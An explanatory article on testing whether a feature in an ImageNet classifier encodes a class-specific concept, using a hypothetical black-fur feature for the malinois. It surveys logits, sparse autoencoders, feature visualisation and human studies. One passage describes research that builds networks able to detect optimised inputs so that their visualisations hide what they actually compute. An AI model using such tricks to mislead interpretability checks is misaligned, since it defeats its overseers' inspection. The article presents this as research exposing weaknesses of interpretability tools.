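# Does one feature in an image classifier encode a class-specific concept? The example of black fur and the malinois

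## What it would mean for one feature to encode black fur for the malinois

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. Many of the classifiers that researchers study learned their classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its standard version has a thousand classes, and about 120 of them are dog breeds, including the malinois, a short-haired Belgian shepherd. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside a neural network until its outputs mostly match the labels, without anyone specifying what a malinois looks like. Anyone who wants to know how the network distinguishes a malinois from a German shepherd therefore has to examine the network's internals.

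Researchers often report that some part of an image classifier stands for a concept, meaning a visual property that people can name, such as black fur or a long snout. They might report, for example, that a neuron encodes black fur for the malinois. This example is a hypothesis, not an established finding. The nearest published fact is that Salient ImageNet, a catalogue of features in an image classifier, lists feature 1770 among the most important for both the malinois and the briard, a French sheepdog. Claims of this kind are common, and they combine several assertions that need different evidence.

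### From pixels to class scores

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. The network processes these numbers in a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer below by weights, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces negative results with zero. The results are the layer's activations. In a convolutional network, a layer repeats one small computation at every position in the image, and the resulting grid of activations is a channel. Early layers respond to edges and later ones to more complex patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits this observation to visualisations that Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published in 2014.

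By the end, the photograph has shrunk to a fairly short list. ResNet-50, a convolutional network that serves as a standard specimen in this research, finishes with 2,048 channels and averages each of them over the whole image, so that a picture of a dog becomes 2,048 numbers. This list is the penultimate layer, the last layer before the class scores. The raw score of a class, its logit, is a weighted sum of the list:

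logit(c) = Σⱼ weight(c, j) × activation(j) + bias(c)

Here c is a class, j indexes the features in the penultimate layer, and the bias is a constant for each class. The activations vary between photographs, but the weights and biases are fixed after training. Each class has its own weight for every feature, so the same feature can raise the score for malinois, lower the score for kelpie (an Australian sheepdog) and have no effect on the score for pizza.

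The last step, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah and colleagues, treats the logits as the evidence for each class and warns that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the alternatives unlikely. The probability of malinois can therefore rise while the evidence for malinois stays the same. Logits have a different weakness because similar breeds collect similar evidence. In *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), maps of the pixels that count for and against a class look much alike across similar dog breeds when they are based on logits, and rather different when they are based on probabilities. The margin, which is the logit of one class minus the logit of a named rival, is often the most useful of the three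 quantities. It is positive when the network gives the first class a higher probability than the rival, and negative when the rival's probability is higher.

### Neurons, directions and SAE features

A feature is a single number computed from the network's activations on a given image. The simplest example is a neuron, which in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 is one of the 2,048 averaged channels. Researchers use "channel", "unit" and "neuron" more or less interchangeably.

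*Feature Visualization* describes all possible combinations of neuron activations as a space with one axis per neuron. A direction is a vector in that space, and its value on a photograph is a weighted sum of neuron activations. Black fur might correspond to a direction with weight 0.6 on one neuron and 0.8 on another, even if neither neuron means much alone. The logit formula also applies to directions, so a step of length one along direction d changes the logit of class c by Σⱼ weight(c, j) × d(j). *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable too, though less often than single neurons.

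Directions are useful because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* shows a neuron in GoogLeNet, an older ImageNet classifier, that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) shows that channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 matters for two classes, "digital clock" and "cauliflower".

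*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two standard explanations for why a neuron responds to more than one concept. The first is that the network's concepts may lie along different axes from its neurons. If two concepts are each aligned with their own neuron and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. The second is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some of their directions have to overlap.

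Superposition works because most concepts are absent from most images. Suppose a layer represents three concepts as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present, at strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the concept exactly. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel, and the layer's activity is the same as if none were present. Concepts can therefore share dimensions with little interference if they rarely appear together, as with clocks and cauliflowers. Black fur and dogs' muzzles appear together very often, so if a black-fur neuron has a second, unrelated meaning because of superposition, that meaning is more likely to be something rarely seen with dogs.

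A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for pulling such mixtures apart. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features drawn from a large set. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds x from the list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives a common training objective, averaged over many inputs:

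minimise ‖x − dec(enc(x))‖² + λ‖enc(x)‖₁

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, and the λ term penalises using many features at once. Some SAEs enforce sparsity more directly by keeping only the largest few values. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes one with 8,192 features, trained on ImageNet. An SAE feature is a number from the encoder together with a direction in the decoder. It is as much a product of the SAE as of the classifier, because the rebuilt activations only approximate the originals. Hesse and colleagues criticise the method for this limitation.

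### Where a malinois is black

A malinois does not have much black fur. *Belgian Shepherd Dog* (2002), the breed standard of the Fédération Cynologique Internationale (FCI), an international federation of kennel clubs, treats the malinois as one of four varieties of a single breed. It allows the malinois only a fawn coat with a black overlay and a black mask. The overlay is black tips on fawn hairs, and large black patches are a fault. The mask should cover the lips, the corners of the mouth and the eyelids in a single black zone, and a dog without a mask cannot compete. The Kennel Club's *Belgian Shepherd Dog (Malinois)*, the British standard, compares the overlay to a light dusting and adds that it develops with age, so a young malinois may hardly show it.

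A feature that responds to expanses of black fur would therefore respond weakly to most malinois. It would respond strongly to the groenendael, a long-haired variety of the same breed that has its own ImageNet class and for which the FCI accepts "only uniform black". ImageNet also includes the schipperke, the flat-coated retriever and the Newfoundland, which are typically black, and the Rottweiler, the Doberman and the Gordon setter, which are black with tan markings, so black fur is not specific to the malinois.

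A black mask on a fawn coat is closer to what a dog show judge would look for in a malinois, but other breeds have it too. Pugs and bullmastiffs commonly do, though their heads look very different from a malinois's. Many German shepherds, which people often mistake for malinois, also have it.

### Content, specificity and use

The statement "this feature encodes black fur for the malinois" combines three claims, each of which can be true when the other two are false. The claim about content is that black fur raises the feature's activation. The claim about specificity is that the feature is tied to the malinois and not to other breeds. The claim about use is that the feature raises the malinois score.

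It is hard to determine what a feature encodes, because its activity can correlate with several things at once. Neuroscientists have had this problem with brain cells for decades. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a brighter patch beside a darker one. The cell's activity correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects and with a small element of texture, and correlation alone gives no reason to prefer one of these descriptions over the others.

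Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, make a similar point with apples. If the red apples in an experiment tend to be ripe and the green ones do not, a response to redness will look like a response to ripeness. They suggest adding apples that are green and ripe, then checking whether the response still varies with ripeness among apples of the same colour. They write s for the property of interest, r for the response and n for a rival property, and test whether I(s; r | n), the information that r carries about s given n, is above zero. The same test can be applied to dogs, with the amount of black fur as s and the breed as n. Labradors can be black, yellow or brown, so a feature that encodes black fur should respond more strongly to photographs of black Labradors than to photographs of yellow or brown ones.

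A representation must also be able to misrepresent, according to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). One neuron in *Feature Visualization* responds to dog fur and also to a spoon of similar texture and colour. Its response to the spoon is a mistake if it detects fur, but correct if it detects a certain brownish texture. We can't tell whether the response is a mistake until we establish what the neuron represents.

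Specificity covers two different things. A feature is class-specific in response if it is active on images of one class and hardly any other. It is class-specific in effect if changing it alters the score of one class and hardly any other. In terms of the logit formula, response is a matter of activation(j) across photographs and effect is a matter of weight(c, j) across classes, so nothing in the arithmetic forces the two to agree. A feature could be active on malinois photographs alone and still carry high weights for every shepherd dog. Training does pull them together to some extent. A feature that is active on groenendaels and raises only the malinois score will cause errors, and training will tend to shrink that weight unless other features compensate. (Pohl and colleagues use "specificity" in yet another sense, for I(s; r)/H(r), the proportion of the variability in a response that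 the property explains.)

A feature that responds to, or affects, several classes is a shared feature. Sharing is not a defect. According to *ConceptExplainer* (2022), stripes are among the most influential concepts in GoogLeNet for both the zebra and the lionfish, and "stripes" is as good a description of the concept as it would be if the concept influenced only one class.

Read strictly, the black-fur hypothesis has a problem even before any experiment. A feature that responds to black fur wherever it occurs will also respond to a groenendael, a Belgian shepherd with black fur, so its response is not specific to the malinois. The hypothesis could still be true in one of two weaker senses. The feature might respond to black fur in many breeds while the classifier uses it mainly to identify the malinois, although training tends to undo this arrangement. Or the feature might respond to the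 particular pattern of black fur on a malinois, in which case "black fur" is a loose name for what it encodes.

Finally, whether the classifier uses the feature is a causal question. Baker and colleagues stress that a state can carry relevant information in an easily readable form and still affect nothing downstream. Pohl and colleagues regard direct intervention on the response as particularly strong evidence of use. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from a statistical trace in the activations to an account that correctly predicts the outcome of new interventions. A correlation between the feature and black fur belongs near the bottom of that scale.

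In the penultimate layer one can simply calculate the effect on the class scores. The following numbers are invented. A photograph of a malinois gives some feature an activation of 3.0, and the feature has these weights:

| Class | Weight (invented) | Contribution to the class's logit | Added to the malinois's margin over this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malinois | 0.9 | 2.7 | – |
| German shepherd | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
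| Kelpie | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The feature adds 2.7 to the malinois logit, but how strongly it favors the malinois over another breed depends on how much it adds to that breed's logit. It is strong evidence for the malinois over the kelpie, because it raises the margin by 1.8 and so multiplies the odds by e^1.8, or about six. It raises the margin over the German shepherd by only 0.3, which improves the odds by about a third. If the weight for the groenendael were 1.0, the feature would still add 2.7 to the malinois logit but would reduce the malinois's margin over the groenendael by 0.3. Ablating the feature, which here means setting it to zero, would reverse exactly these amounts, because the last step is a plain sum. The effect of ablating a feature in an earlier layer is less simple, because the layers in between can amplify or cancel the change.

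Another reason not to rely on the 2.7 is that the prediction depends only on the differences between the classes' logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. If we raised this feature's weight by 5 for all thousand classes, its contribution to the malinois logit would rise from 2.7 to 17.7, but the classifier would give the same answers.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, found the same pattern in a real network, a variant of ResNet-50. Several concepts that strongly raise the beagle score also raise the English foxhound score, so part of their effect cancels in the margin between the two. Less of the effect cancels in the margin between the beagle and the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often.

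### Rival hypotheses

Suppose a feature is highly active on malinois photographs and has a large positive weight for the malinois. The feature may encode black fur for the malinois, but at least five other descriptions also fit. All of them predict high activation on an ordinary picture of a malinois standing on grass, and their predictions differ only on other pictures.

The feature may detect black fur in any breed. In that case it should be more active on groenendaels and Newfoundlands than on malinois. Features roughly like this seem to exist. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) examines the three penultimate-layer neurons most relevant to one dog class and describes them as detectors of legs, ears and fur of a specific colour. These labels are the paper's own interpretation of the pictures, but detectors of such parts could clearly help classify many breeds.

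The feature might instead detect the whole malinois, with black fur often present when it is active. It would then be specific to the malinois but would not encode black fur. It should still respond strongly to a malinois with its face turned away, and only weakly to a close-up of black fur.

Another candidate is a conjunction, such as a black mask on a fawn coat. A groenendael lacks the fawn and a yellow Labrador lacks the mask, so neither would activate such a feature much, while a pug might activate it strongly. A colour experiment in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) shows that classifiers depend on more than the black in a dog's coat. A classifier that had recognised 42 photographs of Rottweilers and 36 of Gordon setters recognised at most one of each breed after two colour channels were swapped. Black pixels look the same after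 such a swap, because their red, green and blue values are all close to zero. The tan markings and the background change, so the black alone was not enough for the classifier to recognise these dogs.

Görgün and colleagues note that a neuron for some facial feature of animals may correlate with grass because so many of the animals in the training photographs stand on it. Similarly, malinois often work as police and military dogs. If enough of the ImageNet photographs show harnesses, uniforms or training fields, a feature for one of those could have a high malinois weight even if it doesn't respond to fur.

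The last possibility is that the feature has several unrelated meanings, one of which is black fur. Hesse and colleagues test for this when a channel matters to two classes. Such a channel may reflect one concept that both classes share, as with different dog breeds, or two unrelated concepts. For each class, they calculate how much every channel in the layer below contributes to the channel in question. If the cosine similarity between the two contribution profiles is below a threshold (0.5 in the experiments), they count the channel as polysemantic. The similarity for clock and cauliflower was 0.47, just below the threshold.

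A feature can also mix related concepts. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes channels in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 that encode both the presence of concepts from one class and the absence of concepts from closely related classes. The activation of a malinois feature of this type might increase with a black mask and decrease with the black saddle of a German shepherd. Black fur would then raise or lower the activation, depending on where on the dog the fur is.

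## What pictures of a feature show and leave out

Researchers usually start interpreting a feature by making pictures of it. They compute an image that activates the feature as strongly as possible, collect the photographs in a dataset that activate it most, or colour a photograph according to where the feature is active. In their basic form, all three methods use only the feature's activation and not the class scores, so the pictures are mainly useful for testing the claim about content.

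### Computing an image that activates the feature

Training keeps the photographs fixed and adjusts the weights. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. It usually starts from random noise and repeats one small step many times, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives in essentially this form:

x ← x + η · ∂s(x)/∂x

Here x is the image, s(x) is the feature's activation on it, and η is the step size. The derivative measures how much the activation would change if each pixel value rose slightly, so each step changes all the pixels in the direction that increases the activation. The procedure finds only a local maximum, and a different starting image can lead to a different picture.

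Without further constraints the result is mostly noise. *Feature Visualization* compares it to an optical illusion for networks, full of fine patterns that hardly occur in photographs but activate the feature strongly. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty, called a regulariser:

x* = argmax over x of [ s(x) − λR(x) ]

R(x) is large for images that look unnatural in some specified way, and λ sets how much this counts against the activation. *SALVE* (2025), which applies the method to SAE features, penalises large pixel values and total variation, the amount by which neighbouring pixels differ. It also transforms the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the feature after small changes are strengthened.

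The regulariser affects what the picture looks like. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that it amounts to an assumption about which images are likely, so the picture mixes the feature with that assumption. This matters for black fur. Fur consists largely of fine edges, and *Feature Visualization* warns that penalties on fine patterns suppress real edges along with the noise, so a fur feature may come out smooth. The penalty on large pixel values pulls them towards zero. If zero stands for black, a dark picture may owe its darkness to the penalty. (Many ImageNet classifiers shift the values so that zero is an average colour, in which case the penalty favours a dull grey.)

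A single optimised image may also show only part of what a feature responds to. For the neuron that responds to dog fur and to a similar-looking spoon, the first image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images together and rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and the images mostly had the texture of fur in common. However, rewarding differences can also make eyes appear in images for features that have nothing to do with eyes.

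Newer methods keep the image closer to photographs. MACO, which Thomas Fel and colleagues published in 2023, treats an image as a sum of waves, fixes the strength of each wave at a value typical of photographs and optimises only how the waves line up. VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, imitates the activations that real images produce instead of maximising one activation. For a neuron inside the network, it collects patches of training images that activate the neuron strongly. It records how each channel's activations are distributed over these patches in several layers, then adjusts a new image until its activations have a similar distribution. It compares two distributions by sorting both lists of activations and measuring the difference at each position. Matching distributions discourages the repetition common in maximised images, because a picture with thirty dog eyes has far more high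 activations in an eye channel than a photograph of one dog.

Matching alone would also copy the grass around the animals in the patches. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the neuron, which it computes by layer-wise relevance propagation. This procedure passes a score backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs that contributed to it.

Görgün and colleagues used VITAL to picture the leg, ear and coloured-fur detectors mentioned earlier, which they chose for their relevance to a dog class. That relevance is evidence that the neurons matter for the class, but only the pictures support the labels "leg", "ear" and "coloured fur". They add that a classifier needs such colour detectors to tell so many breeds apart. This would explain why a coloured-fur neuron exists, but it doesn't tie the neuron to any one breed.

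The main results in VITAL's evaluation are for pictures of whole classes. A ResNet-50 assigned 99.9 percent of VITAL's pictures to the intended class, against 29.4 percent of MACO's. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, named the right class for 66.6 percent of VITAL's pictures, close to its 69.1 percent on real photographs. VITAL's pictures were also much closer to photographs than MACO's on a standard measure of realism. In a study, 58 participants rated how well the pictures fitted a class name, described class pictures in their own words, and rated how well a picture of an inner neuron matched image crops that activate it strongly. VITAL did best on all three tasks, but its result on the neuron task is less impressive than it looks because VITAL builds its pictures to resemble such crops. None of these results measures how a neuron affects a prediction.

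Zhou and colleagues go a step further and draw a whole set of images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x))

where p(x) is the probability of x as a natural image and β sets the strength of the feature's influence. With β = 1, an image with activation 3 becomes about twenty times as likely as an equally natural image with activation 0. A diffusion model, which generates realistic images from noise, stands in for p. Four people rated such sets for 100 SAE features, on a scale from 1 to 4 for how clearly the images shared a concept. The average was 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO.

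A clear picture can still be wrong. The more a method relies on information about natural images, the harder it is to tell which parts of the picture come from the classifier. A generator trained on photos of malinois might add a fawn head to a black muzzle, even if the head has no effect on the feature. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that favoring natural images can hide unnatural patterns that the model does use.

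### Collecting the photographs that activate it most

To find the photographs that activate a feature most strongly, one runs a dataset through the network, sorts the photographs by activation and looks at the first nine or so. This requires no optimisation, and the photographs are real. One can also look further down the list to see what activates the feature moderately. The photographs show the feature's range better than a single optimised image does.

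The weakness of this method is that properties occur together in photographs. If the nine photographs that activate the feature most strongly all show malinois, they all show black muzzles, fawn coats, upright ears and perhaps harnesses, and any of these could be causing the activation. Optimisation seemed to offer a solution, because an optimised image needs to contain only what raises the activation.

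The cut-off also matters. Zhou and colleagues show that when high activations are rare, most images above a threshold tend to lie just above it. A small change in the threshold can then replace many of the examples and suggest another meaning. If one instead takes only the few images with the highest activations, they may not be typical of what activates the feature.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, examined features for which top photographs are especially ambiguous. They worked mainly with fine-grained categories such as bird species, where two SAE features can be active on nearly the same images and the same regions and still encode different properties. The features came from vision transformers, networks that cut a photograph into square patches and compute a list of activations for each patch. To separate the properties, Gu and colleagues change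 one feature and turn the result back into an image. If h is the list of activations for a patch, z the feature's value there and w its direction, the edited list is

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

Multiplying a feature's activation by γ leaves it unchanged at γ = 1, removes it at γ = 0 and doubles it at γ = 2. A decoder converts the edited patches into a picture. The photographs that most activated one feature showed birds with pale tails, so the feature could have encoded the tail's colour, its pose or the fact that the bird was flying. Increasing the feature turned the tail white in the decoded picture.

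They measured how much each kind of evidence helps by giving it to GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from OpenAI, and asking which of two similar new photographs activates the feature more. Guessing would give 50 percent. The results for features of DINOv3, a vision transformer from Meta, were:

| Evidence given to the model | Bird species (NABirds), % correct | ImageNet, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Text description only | 62.8 | 74.1 |
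| Top photographs | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| Top photographs and edited reconstructions | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Top and low-activation photographs | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of picture | 74.8 | 76.2 |

The simplest addition, photographs on which the feature is weak, produced the largest gain. Edited reconstructions helped with birds but made the model slightly worse on ImageNet with these features. The reconstructions are also imperfect, since a single patch feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4 percent of the time when Gu and colleagues fed edited images back into the network.

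The bird column is probably the better guide here, because telling dog breeds apart is more like telling birds apart than telling a dog from a teapot. But the judge in this experiment was a model, so the accuracies don't show how much people would learn from the same pictures. For the malinois, useful low-activation photographs would show similar dogs that lack one property, such as a fawn shepherd with a pale muzzle. One can also compute an image that minimises the activation.

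### Drawing a heat map

A heat map shows where in the photograph a feature is active. In a convolutional network, each channel is a grid of activations, one for each region of the photograph. Enlarging this grid to the size of the photograph and overlaying it in colour produces the heat map, whose hottest area marks the highest activation. For an SAE feature in a vision transformer, the grid holds the feature's value in each patch. Salient ImageNet also uses heat maps to show people what a feature responds to.

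A feature can be most active in one part of an image because of something in another part. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention copies information between patches, so a patch of floor can carry information about something elsewhere in the room. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a CLIP feature they label "despair". In one photograph it was most active on background floor, but their method, CaFE, traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the image. They report that the feature activates only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face.

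CaFE uses a version of relevance propagation adapted to transformers. It starts from the feature's activation and estimates how much each patch of the photograph contributed to it. Han and colleagues checked these estimates with an insertion test. They added patches of the photograph to a blank image one at a time, from most to least important, and recorded how quickly the feature's activation returned. They ranked the patches once by CaFE and once by the heat map. CaFE's ranking restored the activation better across the layers they tested, with a modest improvement even for features that were active on the same patches that caused the activation.

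Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and counted how often the heat map pointed to the wrong place. Such mismatches were rare in early layers and most frequent in layer 22, where they affected about 14 percent of the features. A heat map in a late layer is therefore usually a fair guide to the cause, but it may be wrong for any particular feature. The count depends on human judgment about what qualifies as a mismatch, and it comes from one network.

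Standard convolutional networks have no attention, but the same caution applies to them. Each cell in the last grid of a ResNet-50 can draw on pixels far outside the region it covers. If the heat map of a supposed black-fur feature is hottest on a malinois's muzzle, the feature may depend on the muzzle, on the contrast with the fawn forehead or on the whole head. If an insertion test with the muzzle alone restored the full activation, the rest of the head would be unnecessary. If the activation stayed low, it would be wrong to call the feature a muzzle detector, even though the heat map correctly showed where it was active.

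### What people can predict from the pictures

If a picture conveys what activates a feature, people who see it should be able to predict how strongly a new image will activate that feature. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this idea. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit of GoogLeNet and made two copies of each, with a plain square covering a different part in each copy. In one copy the square reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. One group saw images optimised to activate the unit, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Other groups saw other kinds of picture, and one group saw none.

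People chose correctly in 68 percent of trials with optimised images (67 percent in the paper's detailed results) and in 60 percent without any pictures, since an important object is often a good guess. They did about as well with alternatives to the optimised images, at 66 to 67 percent. These included ordinary dataset photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimised images, and photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, which requires no information about the unit, was correct in 63 percent of trials.

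Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored 69 percent with optimised images and 73 percent with photographs, so lack of effort or expertise does not explain the small benefit. Performance varied greatly between units, and people did well on one that apparently responded to yellow and black. The average of 68 percent could therefore reflect a few features that almost anyone can identify from a picture and many that hardly anyone can.

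These results concern single neurons, many of which are polysemantic, and a method from 2017. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested SAE features from six vision transformers and gave participants more information about each feature. Participants saw a MACO image, nine top photographs and a heat map for each photograph, then clicked where they expected the feature to be active on a new photograph. On a scale where chance is 50 and a perfect click scores 100, the median score ranged from 71 for DINOv2, another model from Meta, to 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images. The 2021 experiment used a different scale, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the improvement is due to better pictures. However, people could often locate a feature after seeing all three kinds of picture.

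Naming the feature is harder. In a second task, participants described it in words and rated their confidence. Of the six models, they were most confident about DINOv2's features, with an average of 3.68 out of 5, although people located those features worst and agreed least about what they were. Someone who looks at nine photographs of malinois and confidently writes "black fur" may also be wrong about the feature.

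Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an older test, in which people see a feature's strongest and weakest images and then choose which of two new photographs activates it more. They replaced the strongest images with mid-ranked ones, which show almost nothing about what the feature detects. People still chose correctly 60.0 percent of the time for a ResNet-50, because they could rule out a photograph that resembled the weakest images. The 2021 experiment with covered photographs does not have this flaw, since it used no weakest images and separately measured how well people do without any pictures of the feature.

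### Pictures unconnected to photographs

An optimised image can also mislead in a way that no viewer could notice. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose optimised images had nothing to do with how they processed photographs. For one of these networks, they added a small circuit to GoogLeNet. The circuit contains a detector that distinguished photographs from the artificial images that arise during optimisation with 99.49 percent accuracy. The circuit passes on the activation of, say, a feather unit if the input is a photograph, and that of a doughnut unit if it is artificial. Optimising an image for the circuit's output therefore produces a doughnut, although the output responds to feathers in photographs. The network's accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

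Geirhos and colleagues also used a second trick that needed no detector. Optimised images usually produce far higher activations than any photograph, so the team added units that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the range photographs produce. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made the pictures of all 512 units nearly identical without changing accuracy.

Even a standard classifier, which nobody is likely to have tampered with to hide a malinois feature, can process optimised images differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the class units of an unmodified GoogLeNet. At every layer, they compared the activations produced by a class's optimised image with those produced by photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the network, activations for the optimised image were about as different from those for photographs of its class as activations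 for photographs of other classes were. The similarity increased only in the last third.

That is evidence against the idea that optimised images show how the network processes photographs, but it comes from one network and the older style of image. VITAL's pictures should do better on such a check because the method optimises them to match activations in several layers. For the same reason, a good score would be weaker evidence for VITAL than for a method that doesn't optimise for that match.

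Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that applies however good the optimisation is. Suppose we know which images give a feature its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. We still can't reliably predict whether the activation on a new image will be closer to the highest or the lowest, even if we know that the feature is computed by a neural network. For example, two features might both reach their maximum of 10 on the same close-up of black fur and their minimum of 0 on the same blank wall. Their pictures would be identical, but one feature could have an activation of 9 on a typical malinois and the other an activation of 1.

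This result is about guarantees, so the pictures can still help in practice, as the human experiments suggest they do. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore a network, but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis. They also recommend showing dataset photographs alongside the images, although other researchers have shown that a network can be manipulated to make the photographs misleading too.

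### Choosing pictures by relevance

Even a perfect picture of what activates a feature would not show what the classifier uses it for. A black-fur channel in a middle layer might be most active on a black rug, but if later layers detect no dog in the photograph, that activation may add very little to the malinois score. The same channel might be only moderately active on a malinois's mask and add a great deal to the score.

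*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) addresses this gap. Ordinary relevance propagation passes a class score back to the pixels, producing one heat map where all features' contributions overlap. Concept Relevance Propagation computes R(x | θ), the relevance of each part of the image x under a set of conditions θ, such as the class "dog" and a channel that seems to encode fur. It masks the other channels in that layer on the way back, so only relevance that passes through the chosen channel reaches the pixels. The resulting map shows which parts of the photograph contribute to "dog" through that channel, and the sum of the map measures the channel's contribution.

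Relevance maximisation uses the same quantity to choose example photographs. It ranks them by how much the feature contributes to a given class score, whereas activation maximisation ranks them by activation alone. Achtibat and colleagues report that the two rankings do not always agree, because a feature can be highly active without the model making much use of it. Relevance maximisation can also give a feature a different set of examples for each class. For a feature shared by the malinois and the briard, the malinois examples might show black muzzles and the briard examples long dark hair, a difference that a single list of top photographs could easily hide.

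In the penultimate layer, however, this advantage largely disappears. A feature there has the same weight for a given class in every photograph. If we measure relevance as weight times activation, and the weight for the malinois is positive, ranking photographs by relevance to the malinois gives the same order as ranking them by activation. Both methods therefore select the same pictures, though relevance also gives the size of the feature's contribution to the class score. Relevance maximisation is most informative for earlier layers, where a feature's effect on a class score depends on what else is in the photograph.

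*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, December 2025) presents TEXTER, a method that pictures only the neurons behind a particular decision. TEXTER estimates each neuron's contribution to the predicted class's logit, keeps the six largest contributors and optimises one image to maximise the sum of their activations. It then finds phrases that fit the image. It can also use SAE features instead of neurons.

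Yamauchi and colleagues generated these images for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and gave the images back to the classifiers, which is a more demanding test than asking whether they look clear. A ResNet-50 assigned 92 percent of the images to the class it had originally predicted. A vision transformer did so for only 11 percent with neurons but 99 percent with SAE features. The images can therefore contain enough of what a classifier responds to for it to repeat its prediction.

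For a photograph of a Bedlington terrier, a breed that resembles a lamb, TEXTER's phrases for a ResNet-50 described the silver-grey coat. For a transformer trained without labels, they described a sheep-like face and a narrow muzzle. These descriptions are similar in kind to the black-fur hypothesis. But the phrases come from a list of 130, and a language model wrote 100 of those to describe the predicted class. A list for the malinois would almost certainly include its black mask, whatever the classifier had learned. TEXTER's image also combines six neurons, so black fur in it could not be attributed to any one of them. And because TEXTER selects neurons by their contribution to a logit, all six might raise the German shepherd's logit as much as the malinois's.

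### What a picture of black fur would establish

Suppose an optimised image of some penultimate-layer feature shows black fur, its nine strongest photographs all show malinois, and the heat maps are hottest on their muzzles. These pictures make black fur, a black muzzle and a whole malinois head reasonable candidates for the feature's content, and they make a harness or a training field less likely. Deciding between the candidates requires measuring the feature's activations on photographs that contain some of them but not others, such as a groenendael seen from behind, a pug's face, or a malinois whose muzzle has turned grey with age. The pictures can suggest which photographs to test, but they don't show how strongly the feature activates on them.

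Nine malinois in a row are only limited evidence that the feature is specific to that class. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, roughly 1,280 per class, so the nine show a tiny fraction of the feature's responses. The next hundred photographs in the ranking could be German shepherds with only slightly lower activations. A few groenendaels among the nine, however, would be strong evidence that the feature is not class-specific in response. Whether it is class-specific in effect depends on its weights for the thousand classes, which these pictures don't show.

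The photographs add almost no support for the claim about use. With the invented weights from the earlier table, 0.9 for the malinois and 0.8 for the German shepherd, the feature would contribute heavily to both scores. Choosing photographs by relevance would return the same nine malinois for either class, so it wouldn't reveal that the feature contributes to both.

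## Names given to features by people and by software

People who study pictures of a feature usually name it, and later readers often see only the name. Salient ImageNet contains judgments of this kind for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including the malinois. Software can also propose names for every neuron in a network. Readers can easily read more into either kind of name than the evidence supports.

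### How Salient ImageNet chose and judged features

Singla and Feizi (2021) built the first version of the catalogue in *Salient ImageNet*, using an adversarially trained ResNet-50. In adversarial training, an algorithm alters each training image slightly to cause a mistake, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. The features of the resulting network, called a robust network, are easier to picture because adjusting a photograph to activate one of them tends to produce recognisable changes instead of noise.

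The network has 2,048 penultimate features, far too many to inspect separately for every class. Singla and Feizi therefore ranked them for each class by

importance(c, j) = weight(c, j) × average activation(j)

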